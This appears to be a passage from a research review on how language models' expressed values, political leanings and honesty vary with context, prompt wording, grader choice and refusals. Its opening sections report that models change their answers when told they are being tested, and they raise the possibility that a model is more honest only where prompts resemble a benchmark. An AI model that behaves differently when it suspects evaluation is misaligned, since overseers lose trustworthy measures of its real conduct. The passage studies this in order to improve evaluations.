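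The sentence lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop in all 20 models. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect in 17 models, but with it, civilian victims had the largest effect in 12. This happened mainly because the effect of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79 standard deviations. The effect of civilian victims rose from 0.81 to 0.88, which could be due to chance.

Chupilkin notes that the experiment shows a reaction to being tested but doesn't establish deception. The sentence also mentions human values, so it may tell the model what to care about, not just that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) used a more neutral notice, saying only that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. This notice still greatly reduced the influence of the models' own values on their answers. Without it, most models had shown little sign of suspecting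 a test. *Value Leakage* argues that hidden suspicion probably doesn't explain the original bias, because the notice would have changed nothing if the models had already suspected a test. However, a model that was only mildly suspicious could still react to being told outright.

The company's comparison could mislead if some contexts look more like tests than others. If the English prompts resemble a benchmark and the Spanish sales prompt resembles real work, the model may take extra care to be honest only in English. Running both contexts with and without a test notice would reveal this. If the notice closes the gap in honesty scores, the lower score without it is probably the better guide to real use.

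### How the question is put

The wording around a topic can itself imply an opinion. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared two ways of writing political prompts. The first inserted a topic into a template, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" The second, called fully synthetic, had Claude Opus 4.8 write the whole prompt, using real user prompts as examples. Each method produced 2,700 prompts on six topics, including immigration and the war in Ukraine, and the imagined user was neutral or favoured one side.

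Three people ranked the synthetic prompts about as realistic as real ones, and the templates as less realistic. Three language models distinguished the templates from the other prompts even more sharply, so a model under test may recognise them too. Chalkidis did not test whether recognising a template changes a model's answers.

On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT 5.4 mini's answers to neutral prompts were on average 0.48 points from the middle with templates and 0.07 points with synthetic prompts. Answers to requests for information about climate change scored −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with synthetic prompts, where negative scores indicate support for urgent action. The text inserted into the templates, "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", probably implied that a response was needed. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the difference between the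 methods.

Part of the lean in the templated results therefore came from the prompts. The synthetic results may be skewed too, because a prompt that invites balance will get a more balanced answer, and Chalkidis did not check how strongly each prompt conveyed its stance. A sweep can include both kinds of prompt as levels of a nuisance factor.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, June 2026) compares how language models answer general political questions with how they vote on real decisions. Sixty-six models answered Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare their views with those of candidates. Nine models then voted yes or no on 48 federal referenda held between 2021 and 2026, using official information in German, French, Italian and Romansh.

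Barmettler ordered six Swiss parties from left to right and correlated this order with how often a model agreed with each party. For the eight models that answered enough of the referenda, the average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire, so they agreed most with the left. On the referenda it was +0.34, and most of the models agreed most often with centre parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned in the referenda.

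Two of the models rejected most proposals, Grok 4.20 94% of them and Mistral Large 83%, with similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A model that rejects most changes will disagree with any party that proposes many of them, so a general tendency to vote no can be mistaken for a move to the political centre.

The two instruments also differed in topics and answer scales, and the questionnaire, unlike the main referendum test, included arguments for and against each proposal. Barmettler argues that the change of scale can't explain the reversal, but a model with fixed views could still agree with different parties on different proposals. To isolate the effect of concreteness, a researcher would write each proposal both as a general principle and as a decision with costs, then test both versions with each answer scale.

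*Knowing But Not Doing*, from January 2026, comes closer to this because its questionnaire and scenarios measure the same ten Schwartz values. Ten models and 47 people completed the questionnaire and then chose among actions in everyday dilemmas. Their scores on the two correlated at only 0.32 on average for the models and 0.41 for the people. The models' questionnaire profiles barely changed in Chinese, with correlations of at least 0.954, as mentioned earlier, so a score can be steady across languages and still predict decisions poorly. The study did not test the decisions in Chinese.

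Forcing a choice can also hide that a model has no clear preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the values that 24 models said they preferred with the values they favored when answering dilemmas. When the abstract questions about values allowed "equal preference" or "depends" as answers, the models chose one of these at least 48% of the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, leaving out these undecided answers raised the correlation between stated values and forced decisions from about 0.2 to 0.7.

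When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many models made too few clear choices to rank the values, so this drop doesn't show that their stated and actual preferences conflict. The company should therefore report how often a model is undecided in each context, as well as which side it takes.

### Grader error and missing answers

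An insensitive grader can miss a shift in a model's answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared models' willingness to comply with harmful requests under different framings, such as a hypothetical situation. A keyword-search grader found a significant effect in one of 140 comparisons, while a language-model grader found 21. Either number could be wrong, so people need to check a sample of the grades from both.

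Graders may agree on the direction of a change but disagree about how common the behaviour is. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, the trained model and a separate grader both judged that training made the model more likely to accept the user's framing of a problem, but they flagged this behaviour at very different rates. If the company grades its nurse answers with one model and its sales-agent answers with another, it could mistake a difference between graders for a persona effect.

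Using the same grader in every context doesn't remove the problem if the grader's errors depend on the context. Chalkidis used three graders, from China, Europe and the United States. They agreed least about the war in Ukraine, where the Chinese grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, differed most from the other two. They also agreed less on answers to synthetic prompts than on answers to templates, probably because the answers to synthetic prompts were more hedged. High overall agreement can therefore hide a context in which graders disagree, so the company should check its graders for each persona, as it already does for each language.

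Refusals cause a different error because the remaining answers may not be typical. In one part of *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120B was asked to divide points between its own group and another. When the prompt named the experiment and used familiar groups, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona, but only 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the disagreeable one. Comparing favouritism across these conditions using only the remaining answers would mean comparing samples that refusals had filtered differently. The refusals were almost missed because the software did not recognise their curly apostrophes and recorded them as unreadable output.

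A simple calculation shows how much refusals could matter. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions and says yes to a share *p* of those, its yes rate over all questions lies between

a × p and a × p + (1 − a)

The lower limit on the yes rate counts every refusal as a no, and the upper limit counts every refusal as a yes. In Barmettler's study, Mistral Large voted yes on 17% of the referenda presented in German and 82% of those it answered in Romansh. But it refused 42% of the Romansh ones, so its yes rate in Romansh could be anywhere from 0.58 × 0.82 = 48% to 90%. Even the lower limit is far above 17%, so refusals alone can't explain the difference between the languages. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 98% of the short German prompts, the limits range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. It refused only 13% when the German prompt contained the full official text, so its refusals also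 depend on context.

### Do models have stable values?

One side of this dispute takes dependence on context as evidence that models have no single, stable set of values. Trhlik and colleagues found that models made different trade-offs in different writing tasks, and they describe a family of stances that varies with context. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* treats a model as containing a distribution of human values, with context affecting which ones it expresses.

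The evidence for stable values includes a study by Mazeika and colleagues, which Trhlik and colleagues set out to test. It found coherent preferences across 500 outcomes, and these held when the prompts were translated into seven languages, reworded or given unrelated text. Trhlik and colleagues also found that the broad ordering of outcomes was stable. Models may therefore have stable preferences when the difference between outcomes is large, as between a nuclear war and a small loss of money, even when their finer trade-offs are unstable.

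Defenders of stable values also argue that forced choices exaggerate how much a model's values shift. *Mind the Gap* supports this for questions on which a model is nearly indifferent, since a small influence can then reverse a forced answer. But the size and direction of the effect of answer format are disputed. *GYROval* reviews one study in which cultural differences grew when models could answer freely, and another in which multiple-choice and open answers were similarly consistent. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that the methods used to prompt a model and sample its answers can make its values look either closer to people's or further away. Forced choices are therefore a reason to test another format, but they don't justify dismissing every shift.

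A second reply is that a model playing a role is just complying with an instruction. This applies well to explicit personas, such as the political ones used by Bućan and colleagues, but less well to the writing tasks, which did not ask the model to adopt a persona. Those tasks may still imply what the user wants to hear, and Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a changed preference from a changed guess about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel's results make such guesses a plausible explanation.

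People's answers vary too. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, participants gave the same answer only 69% of the time when a few dilemmas were repeated later in the session with the options reordered. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that no model kept the same ranking of moral principles in all six sets of dilemmas when the options changed places. The best, GPT-5.2, did so in three. The study notes that people show similar reversals, but still considers such reversals a fault because the order of the options is morally irrelevant.

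Models and people don't always react to the same changes. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that models respond to rewording that leaves human answers unchanged. Models can also fail to respond to changes that affect people's answers. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people judged a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners much less moral than one to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, while models rated the two about equally. A model whose answers vary as much as people's is therefore not necessarily as consistent. A fair comparison would test people and models with the same changes of context and check whether both respond to the changes that matter.

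The evidence is strong against a fixed score that holds in every context, but it doesn't suggest that the answers are merely random. Van Nuenen found that in 37.9% of moral dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after small edits but changed when the story was told from a different point of view. Trhlik and colleagues found that all five models moved towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script. A model could have a stable rule that takes context into account, much as a person might be frank with friends and tactful with customers. To test for such a rule, a researcher could fit one to half of the contexts and use it to predict the answers in the rest. Accurate predictions would show that the pattern is stable, though it might still come from the model's guesses about what each user wants.
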